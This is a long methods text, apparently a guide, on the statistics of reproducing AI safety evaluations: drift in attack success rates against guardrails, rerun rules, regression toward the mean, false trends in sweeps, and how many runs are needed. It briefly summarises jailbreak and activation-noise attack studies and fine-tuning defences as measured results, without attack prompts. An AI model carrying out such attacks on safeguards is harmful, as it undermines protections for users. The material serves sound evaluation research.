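A rerun usually happens on a different day from the original, sometimes months later, so a standard deviation from one afternoon's repeats may understate how much results vary. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured day-to-day drift in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of guardrails, which are input filters built on classifiers. They tested 18 combinations of model, attack and defence on more than one day under the same conditions. The attack success rates differed between days by 0 to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 6.

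If each combination was measured twice and the noise was roughly normal, these figures would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2 to 2.6 points per measurement. That is a useful starting estimate for similar tests of an existing defence, but it would be too small for the 12% and 19% example because it leaves out variation from retraining.

The repeats also covered only the combinations that happened to have results from several days, and these may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues treat the smallest differences in their paper as only suggestive because those differences fall within the range of drift.

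The largest of the 18 measurements is 10 points, but a nineteenth from the same distribution would have a 1 in 19 chance of exceeding it. A difference of more than 10 points could therefore still be noise.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, make this distinction for web agents, which operate a browser. When they repeated three tests of 224 tasks, between 12% and 14% of the outcomes changed, but success rates moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. They treat each of those movements as a single draw from the noise, so they calculate a threshold from the number of changed outcomes. As with the frozen model's verdicts, d changes give a standard deviation of about √d outcomes, or 2.3 to 2.5 points here. Their threshold is 3.8 to 4.2 points, almost twice the largest movement they observed.

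That threshold is about 1.645 standard deviations. An unchanged system would exceed it in either direction about 10% of the time, so the usual 5% standard would require a difference of 4.5 to 5 points. Wei and colleagues also consider the threshold a minimum, because changes that earlier runs leave on the test websites can push later results in one direction.

### Choosing the rule before the rerun

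Someone who has already seen the 19% can choose the criterion that gives the answer they want. The 19% passes with the prediction interval and fails with the confidence interval of the mean, and a margin of 8 points would look more reasonable than it did beforehand. Writing down the measure, the criterion and the margin before the rerun prevents this.

Zhang and colleagues did this for the main result in their guardrail study, which was the gap between attack success rates under two scoring methods. In one, the defence read the disguised attack as an attacker would send it. In the other, it read the plain request behind the disguise, which a real defence would never see. Before the second round, they decided to compare the gaps rather than the rates, because a change in the model that affected both rates equally would cancel out. They then collected all 32 combinations of model, defence,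 disguise and scoring method again, which gave 12 gaps to compare.

The gaps changed by a median of 3 points, and 11 of the 12 changed by no more than 10. The other gap fell from 23 points to 10, for a defence that uses a caption of the image to recheck its answer. For the defence with the largest gaps, the four values went from 24, 47, 30 and 43 points to 21, 44, 24 and 43.

This exception is less surprising than it looks, because a change in a gap involves four measured rates, while the drift figures compare two. Independent noise would therefore make a change in a gap about √2 times as large as the drift. Dividing 13 points by √2 gives about 9, within the range of the earlier drift. Even without that adjustment, if all 30 changes came from the same distribution, there would be a 40% chance (12/30) that the largest was among the 12 new ones. Zhang and colleagues reasonably concluded that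 the order of the defences reproduced, but that the size of an individual gap for the caption-based defence could be wrong by about half.

For a third defence, two of the gaps changed sign between the rounds. All four values were small, so under the rule they had already chosen, this counted as no effect both times. Without that rule, they could easily have reported that the effect had reversed.

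In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues set three questions, and the rules for answering them, before they had data from two further runs of the whole experiment. They asked how far the results would drift, whether any defence would become both safe and usable in some run, and whether each component would change the attack success rate in the same direction every time. They also decided to keep the three runs separate, because their measure counts a request as broken if any of eleven attacks succeeds. Pooling the runs would have given the attacker three times as many tries and made every defence look worse.

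The largest spread across the three runs was 8 points for one model and 10 for the other, and the median spreads were 3.0 and 3.5. Of 20 effects, 19 had the same direction in every run. The exception was the effect of adding a preprocessing step to the LlamaGuard-3 classifier, which was +4, +13 and −3 points on one model. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited their claim that the step made this classifier less safe to the other model, where the effects were +8, +14 and +12.

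Agreement in direction is a lenient criterion for any one effect, because three runs of pure noise will all have the same sign 25% of the time. Agreement on 19 out of 20 effects is much more convincing, although the effects are not independent.

The replication also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of the results table, which combined one run that used corrected versions of two attacks with two runs that used the old versions. Part of the apparent drift therefore came from the difference between versions. After Zhang and colleagues repeated the affected attacks, the spread became slightly smaller for one model and a point larger for the other. Their account of the repair is inconsistent. They write in one passage that all three runs used the corrected attacks, and in another that all three used the old ones. The runs would be comparable either way, but it is unclear which version of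 the attacks the figures describe.

### Changing the rule afterwards

Sometimes a rerun fails a matching rule, and the rule then turns out to be unsuitable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report such a case. They reran the analysis code released with TRACE, a dataset that compares how AI agents continue a task with and without a new summary of their earlier steps. They used the same data and required all six output tables to match the originals byte for byte. Four tables matched. The two that didn't contained bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result varies across many random samples drawn from the data.

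Pakhomov and Nijkamp decided that they couldn't reasonably expect an exact match because the bootstrap had no fixed seed. They logged a new rule for those two tables, which both met: the main estimates had to be identical apart from negligible rounding, the intervals had to overlap, and no interval could change from including zero to excluding it.

The explanation was wrong, because the released code did set a seed. The rerun had used Python 3.10, but the package required 3.11 or later. With a supported version, all six tables matched byte for byte, so the original rule had been suitable. The likely cause of the mismatch was a difference in rounding between Python versions, although the exact calculation was not traced.

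The largest mismatch was about 10⁻¹⁵. A missing seed could not plausibly explain differences that small, because a bootstrap with different random samples would normally change an interval in the third or fourth decimal place.

An amendment is legitimate if the rule failed for a reason unrelated to what it was meant to check, and someone has tested that explanation. Here, the rule was meant to check whether the same data and code gave the same results. Rounding in the fifteenth decimal place is irrelevant to that, so a numerical tolerance would have been a good amendment. But the team should have searched the code for a seed and tried a supported Python version before changing anything. The paper does report the original failure, the date order and the team's mistaken reason, so readers can judge the amendment.

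The new rule must also be strict enough to catch a real problem. Overlapping intervals are a poor test on their own, because two averages of 12 ± 3 and 17 ± 3 have overlapping 95% intervals, but their difference, 5 ± 4.2, is significant. In this case, the requirement for identical estimates made up for that weakness.

Amending the rule for deciding a match is harder to defend when the result is noisy. Suppose a team fixes a margin of 5 points, finds that the noise is larger than expected, and widens the margin to 8. The margin is the largest difference that is acceptable in practice, and extra noise does not make a less safe model more acceptable. The team should do more runs or report the result as undecided.

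### Why the best published results get worse

A rerun of an unusually good result will probably look worse, even if it is done correctly, because of regression toward the mean. A very low attack success rate usually reflects both a good defence and good luck, and only the defence carries over to the next run.

The effect can be calculated in an invented example. Suppose the true attack success rates of many defences average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between defences, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 4 points. The formula for choosing the best checkpoint applies here too, so the real share of a result's distance from the average is 5²/(5² + 4²), or 61%. For a defence that scored 8% in a single run, the expected result of a rerun is

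20 − 0.61 × 12 = 12.7%

The rerun has about an 82% chance of being worse than the published figure, even if nobody made a mistake. If the published 8% had been an average of five runs, the expected rerun result would be 9.4%, because averaging reduces the effect of chance.

Publication strengthens regression toward the mean because researchers are more likely to write up a method that did well, and they may have tried several seeds or versions first. Readers then pay most attention to the lowest rate in the field. Likewise, a rival method that did unusually badly in a comparison will tend to improve when someone reruns it. Regression toward the mean was probably part of the reason new seeds reversed RepNoise's single-seed wins over BECON.

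A prediction interval around a selected result is therefore centred on the wrong value. The best remedy is to estimate the recipe's average from new runs alone.

Regression toward the mean does not explain every failed reproduction. In the example, the rerun has an expected value of 12.7% and a standard deviation of about 5 points. A result of 17% would be ordinary, but 30% would be more than three standard deviations away, and luck in the original run would be a poor explanation for it.

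### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a mismatch is too large to be noise, the original and the rerun must differ in some component, such as the data, the prompt template, the judge or a software library. A team can find the cause by changing one component at a time and seeing which change removes the gap. If it changes several at once and the gap disappears, it won't know which change was responsible.

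In this invented example, the original setup gives 12% and the new one gives 24%. Each figure is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original setup | 12% |
| New setup | 24% |
| New setup with the original judge | 23% |
| New setup with the original software library | 25% |
| New setup with the original prompt template | 14% |
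| Original setup with the new prompt template | 22% |

The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 1-point changes for the judge and the library are within the noise. The template accounts for about 10 of the 12 points. Putting the new template into the original setup (last row) reproduces most of the gap, which confirms this. If swapping a component changed the result in only one of the two setups, that component would probably be interacting with something else, and the team would have to change components in pairs.

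With single runs, this search could easily blame the wrong component. It is cheapest to start with the judge, which needs no new answers.

A large gap between two results can suggest that they came from different experiments. When Zhang and colleagues first searched their records for repeated measurements, some results seemed to have drifted by 43, 44 and 51 points, far more than the 10 points they eventually found. These were different experiments that looked the same in the records. In one case, the saved defence settings were byte-for-byte identical, but one version also had an extra safety instruction, which the software stored elsewhere. In another, two folders had the same name for a processing step, but one experiment put the harmful request only in an image and the other also included it as text.

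A similar mistake affected the tests of harmless requests in *Blind, Not Weak*. Zhang and colleagues had drawn a more balanced set of requests, and the results didn't match the earlier ones. The mismatch came from an error in the new files, although the new sample had seemed the obvious explanation. Each request was supposed to appear only inside an image, but the files also included it in the accompanying text. A classifier that reads only text blocked 74% of the harmless images when that text was present and none when it was removed. The researchers corrected the files and added an automatic check of this setting to every test.

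## Reading a sweep: when a noisy point is not a trend

When a sweep has only a few points, each from a single run, noise alone often produces what looks like a rise, a fall or a turning point.

If three settings make no difference to the attack success rate, their measured rates differ only by chance. Without ties, the rates can fall in six orders, all equally likely. Two of these rise or fall throughout, so a trend appears one time in three. In the other four, the middle setting has the highest or lowest rate, so a peak or dip appears two times in three. A plot of three different rates therefore always shows a trend, a peak or a dip, even when the setting has no effect.

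With more settings, the points rarely fall in perfect order, but the gap between the highest and lowest grows. The table applies when the setting has no effect and the noise is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Settings in the sweep | Chance of a perfect rise or fall | Average gap between highest and lowest | Chance that at least one point is over 2 standard deviations from the true rate |
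|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 6.8 points | 13% |
| 4 | 8% | 8.2 points | 17% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 10.1 points | 24% |
| 10 | almost zero | 12.3 points | 37% |

A single point has a 95.45% chance of falling within two standard deviations of the mean, so the chance that at least one of ten points falls outside that range is 1 − 0.9545¹⁰, or 37%.

A standard deviation of four points is plausible, but some experiments have much less noise. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tests ways to keep a model safe while it learns one task after another, the attack success rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points over three seeds. The gaps in the table scale with the standard deviation, while the chances stay the same.

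Chance trends are even more common when the points are successive checkpoints of one training run. If each checkpoint's rate is the previous rate plus a random step, four checkpoints will steadily rise or fall one time in four, compared with one time in twelve if the rates are independent. Plotting several measures also makes a chance trend more likely. With four independent measures over three settings, there is about an 80% chance (1 − (2/3)⁴) that at least one steadily rises or falls.

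### A seed table that looks like two trends

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that adds random noise to a model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. They repeated the attack with three seeds to check how much the results depended on the random draw, using the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, which has had safety training.

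| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66% | 60% | 55% | 6 points |
| Instruction-tuned | 42% | 56% | 65% | 12 points |

Gu and colleagues present these numbers as a stability check and draw no trend from them. If the column headings were 10%, 20% and 30% safety data, the attack success rate would seem to fall steadily for one model and rise steadily for the other. A reader could easily conclude that safety data helps an untrained model and interferes with a trained one. Yet two independent rows of three values will both rise or fall steadily by chance one time in nine. The pattern also depends on the order of the columns. With seed 45 first, the same numbers show a peak for one model and a dip for the other.

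The researchers attacked each of the 32 layers separately with 100 harmful requests and reported the attack success rate for the most vulnerable layer. Each percentage is therefore the highest of 32 noisy rates, and the layer that produces it may differ from seed to seed.

At any one layer, noise that affects each request independently would have a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. The instruction-tuned model's 12 points is more than twice that, so the random draw probably makes many requests easier or harder at the same time.

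Gu and colleagues describe this variation as not substantial, which is hard to accept. The instruction-tuned model looks 24 points safer than the base model with seed 42, but 10 points less safe with seed 48. Their main results all use seed 42. Their proposed defence lowered this instruction-tuned model's peak rate from 35% to 30% on a separate test set. If the seed noise on that test set is close to 12 points, a 5-point drop cannot show that the defence helped. Another model's rate fell from 60% to 28%, which would be much harder to attribute to the seed.

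A second measure from the same runs, the percentage of requests for which the attack worked on at least one layer, hardly changed. It stayed between 92% and 99% for both models, partly because a rate so close to 100% has little room to vary. A noise estimate for one measure can therefore be useless for another, even when both come from the same runs.

### Sweeps that changed with new seeds

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to choose the one true statement out of three about an image. Their work is a good example because they repeated an entire sweep, although it is not a safety defence. They first trained on four amounts of data with seed 42, then trained again with three new seeds at each amount. The table gives the share of wrong answers on 1,000 test items.

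| Training examples | Seed 42 | New seeds | Mean of the new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.9%, 3.9%, 4.1% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.3%, 4.1%, 3.7% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 3.8%, 4.4%, 4.0% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 3.8%, 4.5%, 3.9% | 4.07% |

With seed 42, more data seemed to reduce the errors steadily up to 2,600 examples, but with the new seeds the amount of data made no visible difference. The original trend came almost entirely from its first point, which was about three standard deviations worse than the new runs at the same setting.

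The first step of the seed-42 curve, from 2,000 to 2,348 examples, was a statistically significant change of −1.0 points (95% interval −2.0 to −0.1). But that interval accounts only for the choice of test items, not for training noise. Using seed 42 at every size did not remove this noise, probably because changing the amount of data changes the batches and therefore every later update.

Between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, the error rate in the new runs changed by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.7. This rules out the 1.4-point fall seen with seed 42, but not an improvement of a few tenths of a point.

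*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar trend that did not replicate, in a model that operates a computer screen. In a single-seed sweep, one success measure rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as the training sample grew from 4 to 16. Three seeds that selected different training data gave averages of 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.24.

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that combines two existing methods for protecting a model against harmful fine-tuning. They varied the strength of one method at a time, attacked each resulting model, and counted how many of ten harmful prompts it still refused. They ran each setting once, without a fixed seed.

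As the second strength increased, the model refused 30%, 40%, 30% and 30% of the prompts, so refusals peaked at the default setting. But the researchers had trained the default version twice, and the other run refused 20%. With that run in the table, the default setting would have shown a dip instead of a peak. The sweep of the first strength gave 40%, 20%, 40% and 40%, and its 20-point dip is the same size as the difference between the two default runs, which used identical settings.

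Akram and colleagues point this out themselves and advise against tuning the first strength to improve refusals. They are more confident in their other result, that a higher first strength leads to less harmful content. An automatic moderation score, for which lower is safer, went from 0.340 to 0.352, 0.329 and 0.221. This trend also depends on one point, since the first three values are nearly equal. The score is an average over ten answers, each scored between 0 and 1, so one answer changing from very harmful to harmless could lower it by almost 0.1, and one or two such changes could account for the whole drop. They rightly call this an observed pattern and say that establishing it would take more prompts and several seeds.

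### A refusal probe with three different results

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own answers to maths problems and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. With a training method that kept only the correct answers, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points across the checkpoints. A safety team could be quick to report this as a trend, but the test had only ten prompts, so the fall amounted to one fewer refusal.

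The rate did not fall steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint, which the paper describes as characteristic of noise. That pattern is weak evidence by itself, because a real effect can also reverse. Xu and colleagues ran a better test by repeating the measurement with more prompts. They wrote 50, sampled four answers to each, and ran the whole probe three times on the same stored checkpoints. They also tested a second training method, which kept the answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts.

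| Training method | 10 prompts | 50 prompts, first replicate | Second replicate | Third replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps correct answers | −10 points | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Keeps majority answers | not reported | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The models did not change between replicates, so all the differences within a row of 50-prompt results are measurement noise. The 11.5-point fall in one replicate was statistically significant (95% interval −19.6 to −3.4). Someone who had run only that replicate could have published a finding that majority-vote training erodes safety, but the replicates before and after it do not support that claim.

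The probe collected 200 answers per checkpoint, but the four answers to each prompt were not independent. This made the variance 1.8 to 2.8 times what 200 independent answers would give, which raised the standard error from just over 3 points to about 5. With that much noise, the smallest change the probe would detect 80% of the time is about 11 points, so the probe was too small to settle whether refusals had fallen by 10 points.

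Xu and colleagues conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points. They do not claim that training eroded refusals or that it left them intact. Their bound comes from the power calculation and is not a confidence limit, but the majority-vote results support a similar figure. The changes in the three replicates average −4.5 points, and a single replicate has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging reduces only part of this error because all three replicates used the same prompts. The lower end of the 95% interval is between −9 and −12 points, depending on how much of the error the replicates share.

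More answers to the same 50 prompts would not help much. Detecting a change of 5 points instead of 11 would take about 240 prompts (50 × (11/5)²).

### When the noise floor is also a noisy point

A team can compare the swings in a sweep with a noise floor, such as the largest change in a frozen-model control, but that floor is itself one noisy point if the team measured the control only once.

Xu and colleagues first measured a false alarm rate of zero, but over 110 comparisons the rate was 5.8%. They then tested how many evaluations of the frozen model a reliable estimate needs by recalculating the rate from every subset of their eleven evaluations. With four evaluations, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. It took nine evaluations to stay within 2 percentage points of the full result.

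The size of the changes had the same problem. The largest change in the frozen model's solve rate on any one problem was 0.188 at first and 0.234 over twenty comparisons. If this largest change is used as the noise floor, a trained model that moved by 0.21 would have been above the first floor but below the second. Like the worst result from several attack runs, such a floor is hard to interpret without the number of comparisons. The causes of the noise can vary too, since the batching test showed that the number of requests in flight changes how many verdicts flip.

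A standard deviation has the same weakness. If five runs give a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.4 to 11.5 points. A swing of 10 points would be remarkable if the true value were 2.4, but ordinary if it were 11.5.

### Fitting all the points

A team can avoid being misled by most false trends if it writes down what it expects before running the sweep. For example, it might predict that the attack success rate will fall as the share of safety data rises, and specify which measure it will use to test this and how large a fall would matter. Without such a prediction, any rise, fall, peak or plateau can look like a finding.

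*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) shows the effect of fixing a rule in advance. Before testing a finding on three more training seeds, the researchers declared that a seed would count as a replication only if one main test and two further predictions all held on both of their measures. One of the three seeds passed. Several individual predictions held for every seed, so without the rule the researchers could easily have called the replication mostly successful.

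It also helps to repeat one setting before starting the sweep. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, recommends this after the check was done too late in that project. Three training runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change tested, and it invalidated five conclusions that had already been written.

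Once the team knows the run-to-run standard deviation σ, it can fit a straight line through all the points. For r runs at each setting x, the standard error of the slope is

SE = σ/√(r Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average setting and the sum covers each setting once. If six equally spaced settings have the numbers 0 to 5, the sum is 17.5. With one run each and σ = 4, the standard error is 4/√17.5, or 0.96 points per step. Five steps separate the first setting from the last, so the change across the whole sweep has a standard error of 4.8 points.

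| What the team compares | Runs at each setting | Standard error of the change | Smallest significant change | True change that the test finds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all six settings | 1 | 4.8 points | 9.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Line through all six settings | 3 | 2.8 points | 5.4 points | 7.7 points |
| First and last settings only | 1 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points | 15.8 points |
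| First and last settings only | 3 | 3.3 points | 6.4 points | 9.1 points |

So with single runs, the fitted change has to be at least about 9 points to be significant, and with three runs each, about 5. The last column is higher because, if the true change is exactly at the threshold, noise will put the fitted change below it half the time.

An invented sweep gives attack success rates of 22%, 15%, 19%, 21%, 13% and 16% as the share of safety data increases. In Python, `numpy.polyfit(range(6), [22, 15, 19, 21, 13, 16], 1)` gives a slope of −0.97 points per step, or −4.9 points across the sweep. The 95% interval for the change across the sweep is −4.9 ± 9.4 points, or about −14 to 5, so the data are compatible with both a useful benefit and no benefit. Reporting that safety data lowered the rate from 22% to 13% would be misleading, because noise alone would produce a slightly larger gap between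 the highest and lowest rates on average.

The multiplier of 1.96 in these thresholds applies only if the team knows σ from earlier repeats. If the team can only estimate σ from the scatter of the six points around the line, the multiplier rises to 2.776 and the smallest significant change to about 13 points. If each setting is ten times the previous one, as in one of the sweeps by Akram and colleagues, a line fitted against the raw values depends almost entirely on the result at the largest setting. A logarithmic scale is usually more sensible, and the team should choose the scale before seeing the results.

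### Rerunning an odd point

Sometimes one point in a sweep is far from the rest. Suppose a sweep gives 11%, 12%, 21%, 12%, 10% and 13% (invented numbers, again with a standard deviation of 4 points). The third result is 9 points above both neighbours. The difference between one run and the average of two others has a standard error of 4 × √(1 + 1/2), or 4.9 points, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors.

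That would be weak evidence even if someone had predicted a problem at the third setting, which nobody did. The point attracted attention only because it was the most extreme of six. With ten settings, the threshold for flagging a point would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 11 percentage points, from the true rate to keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the sweep at 5%.

The next step is to rerun the odd setting and both neighbours the same number of times. Suppose four new runs at each give averages of 12.5%, 14% and 11.5%. The middle setting is now 2 points above the average of its neighbours, with a standard error of 4 × √(1/4 + 1/8), or 2.4 points. Most of the spike has gone, but a smaller real bump is still possible, since the 95% interval extends to nearly 7 points.

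This calculation leaves out the original 21% because of regression toward the mean. When six settings have the same true rate, the highest reading is on average 5.1 points above it. Including the original runs would raise the difference from 2 to 3.4 points.

A common shortcut is to rerun only the odd point. The comparison would then still depend on one old run at each neighbour, and the standard error would be 3.5 points instead of 2.4. More seriously, people tend to rerun the points that spoil a pattern. If a team repeats a surprising result until it looks reasonable, but never reruns the lucky results that fit, its curve will become smoother and more convincing without becoming more accurate.

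### Real thresholds and reversals

Too much distrust of odd points can lead a reader to dismiss a real effect, because safety sometimes does change suddenly. In the corrected tests of TAR, the attack made little progress for 500 steps and then succeeded or failed depending on the seed. Fraser and colleagues also point out that it is unsettled whether more epochs of fine-tuning make a model safer or less safe, so the true curve may not go in only one direction.

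A straight line can miss a reversal. If the true rates at six settings are 20%, 14%, 10%, 10%, 14% and 20%, the best-fitting line is flat. The team should therefore also check whether the points are too far from the line to be explained by noise. It squares each setting's distance from the line, adds the squares, multiplies by the number of runs at each setting, and divides by σ². For six settings and a line, noise alone gives a result above 9.5 about 5% of the time. If the measured results exactly equal the true rates in this example, one run at each setting gives 6.3, which is too low to distinguish the reversal from noise. Three runs at each setting give 19, which is very unlikely to come from noise alone.

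Some effects survive a thorough check. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested how unsafe images in the training data affect image generators. The researchers trained five models on data with 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none, then generated images from each model with five seeds. The 95% interval for the share of unsafe output was 21.5% to 22.1% for the first group and 16.7% to 18.8% for the second. The second interval is too narrow because it appears to treat 25 measurements from five models as 25 independent results. Allowing for differences between the five models widens it to roughly 15% to 20%, which is still below the first group. But the repeated runs cover only two levels of unsafe data, so they confirm a difference between those levels but don't show the shape of the curve between them.

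Thresholds can be reproducible too. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies training in which a model learns from its own most common answers and can stop producing varied ones. The researchers had predicted which settings would prevent this collapse, and they repeated their sweeps with new seeds in 132 runs. No run violated a predicted boundary, and the new seeds moved the thresholds by at most one grid step.

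In those tests, no run ended with between 30% and 70% of its cases collapsed. This is a reason to plot the individual runs as well as the averages. If a threshold varies between seeds, the averages at neighbouring settings can form a gentle slope even though every run has a sharp drop.

A finer grid helps to locate a threshold if each new setting has several runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that repeated runs give an attack success rate of about 40% with 4% safety data and about 12% with 6%. The team could make several runs at 5%. If the change is gradual, the results should cluster around 26%. If there is a threshold whose position depends on the seed, some runs should be near 40% and others near 12%. Single runs on a finer grid would be much less useful, because every extra setting is another chance for an odd point.

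Smoothing the curve is a poor substitute for these runs. A common method replaces each point with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the rates are 40%, 40%, 40%, 8%, 8% and 8%, the points on either side of the drop become 29% and 19%, so a sudden change looks gradual. A real spike to 25% among settings at 10% becomes a low plateau at 15%.

Smoothing can also make noise look more like a trend. In a three-point moving average, neighbouring averages share two points, so they tend to move together. For independent random values, three successive averages rise or fall in order half the time, compared with a third of the time for three successive original points. Readers need to see the individual runs behind a smoothed curve before they interpret its shape.

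The amount of noise also depends on the measure, so a reversal in one curve may deserve more attention than the same reversal in another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) followed a refusal-training method over 12 epochs and found that the curves did not move consistently in one direction. Between two seeds at matching epochs, the largest difference was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8 points for refusals of harmless ones. A one-epoch jump of 5 points in refusals of harmless requests would be within that range. The same jump in unsafe answers would be more than twice the largest seed difference, so it would be the better one to rerun first.

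## How many runs to make and how to report them

The number of runs a team needs depends on the smallest difference it has to detect. Suppose it wants to compare a new defence with an old one, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation σ of 4 points. With n runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, so for an 80% chance it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the smallest difference that matters, δ, equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

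n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

For σ = 4 and δ = 5, this gives 2 × 16 × 7.84/25 = 10.04, which rounds up to 11 runs of each defence.

| Smallest difference that matters | Runs of each defence if σ = 4 points | Runs of each defence if σ = 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 63 | 251 |
| 3 points | 28 | 112 |
| 5 points | 11 | 41 |
| 10 points | 3 | 11 |

Halving the difference takes four times as many runs, and so does doubling the noise.

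The 3 in the table is too low. The formula assumes that the team knows σ, but with three runs of each defence it usually has to estimate σ from the same six results. The multiplier then rises from 1.96 to 2.776, and the chance of detecting a true 10-point difference is about 64% instead of 80%. Four runs of each defence are enough to reach 80%. For larger experiments the correction is about one extra run per defence, which rounding 10.04 up to 11 already covers.

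A pilot experiment gives only a rough estimate of σ. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the earlier interval puts σ between 2.4 and 11.5, so detecting a 5-point difference could take from 4 to 83 runs of each defence. It is safer to plan for a σ somewhat above the pilot estimate. The team can also re-estimate σ halfway through and extend the experiment, as long as it doesn't stop as soon as the difference becomes significant. When there is no real difference, testing at five evenly spaced stages and stopping at the first significant result gives a false alarm about 14% of the time.

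The pilot has to use the same measure as the final comparison. A score that counts a request as broken if any of eleven attacks succeeds, as in *Blind, Not Weak*, is noisier than an average, because a change in any one attack can change the result.

If the two defences have different standard deviations, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ² in the formula. At one attack setting, RepNoise and BECON had standard deviations of 14.8 and 1.7 points and differed by 6.8 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 38 runs of each, or 76 in total. Dividing the runs in proportion to the standard deviations would detect the same difference with about 47 runs, 42 of RepNoise and 5 of BECON.

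### Dividing a budget between training and evaluation

A team with limited computing time has to choose between training more models and evaluating each model more often. Let σ_T be the standard deviation from training and σ_E the standard deviation from evaluation, including the attack. If the team trains k models and evaluates each one m times, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_T²/k + σ_E²/(km))

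Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between training runs (σ_T) and 3 points between evaluations of the same model (σ_E). Evaluating one trained model ten times gives a standard error of √(16 + 9/10), or 4.1 points. Evaluating five trained models once each reduces it to √(16/5 + 9/5), or 2.2 points, with half as many evaluations.

In the next example, which uses invented figures, training a model takes as much compute as ten evaluations, and the team's total compute budget is equivalent to 60 evaluations.

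| Evaluations of each model | Models the team can train | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 4 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 1 | 4.0 points |

The best number of evaluations per model is about (σ_E/σ_T)√c, where c is the compute for one training run divided by the compute for one evaluation. Here it is 0.75 × √10, or 2.4. Any number from one to five gives almost the same error, but using all the compute on one model nearly doubles it. If training takes 100 times as much compute as an evaluation, the best number rises to only 7 or 8.

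### Two claims that failed when repeated

"Training another model" can mean changing the seed, collecting new training data, or both. Sahu and Pandey measured the effects of the seed and the data separately in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, a July 2026 study of a 35-billion-parameter model that operates a computer screen. They fine-tuned the model to correct specific mistakes, such as failing to click a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site, and did not study safety defences.

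In one study, researchers collected three independent batches of training data for each of three tasks, trained eight models on each batch, and evaluated each model repeatedly. The evaluation noise was close to zero. On the hardest task, the batch of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for about 10%, so changing only the seed would have missed the largest source of noise. Most of the remaining variance was between runs and was not explained by either factor.

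Taking different samples from one batch was not a good substitute for new data either. On the hardest task, it gave a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.36 for independently collected batches, on a scale where 1 means the model always takes the correct action. A defence trained on a few hundred safety examples could have the same problem, so it is worth collecting those examples again for at least some of the runs.

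Sahu and Pandey withdrew two claims after repeating their experiments. One was that more training data helped in the sweep described earlier. The other was that training could not teach the model to click the remote-jobs filter. An earlier draft had reported 0 successes out of 14 over four attempts and called this a hard limit. When they trained the model with five seeds, it clicked the filter in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations, an average of 53%.

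They explain the original zero as an unlucky draw, since about 30% of runs on this task fail almost completely. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because four independent attempts would all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). The earlier attempts also included other training methods, some of which may really have been worse. But four of the five new models learned to click the filter, so withdrawing the claim was right.

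Sahu and Pandey also estimated how often a comparison between single runs would favour the wrong method. They combined an improvement of 7.7 percentage points, which another team had reported for a similar kind of agent, with the noise on their own harder tasks, a standard deviation of about 30 points. The worse method would score higher in 33% to 44% of comparisons. With an improvement of 20 points, it would still score higher in 25% to 34% of them.

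The upper figures assume that single runs have a standard deviation of 30 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 30 × √2, or 42 points, so a true gain of 7.7 points is only 0.18 standard deviations above zero. If the noise is normal, the measured difference will be negative about 43% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 30, it would be negative only about 9% of the time. The estimate therefore applies only to experiments as noisy as theirs. They did not measure the noise in the study that reported the 7.7 points, so that result may be sound.

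Their calculation shows that the number of runs needed depends heavily on the question. Five or fewer were enough to show that training improved a model that had almost never taken the correct action. Distinguishing two noisy tasks whose success rates differed by 18 percentage points would take about 46 runs of each (the formula above gives 44 for σ = 30).

### Choosing prompts and pairing results

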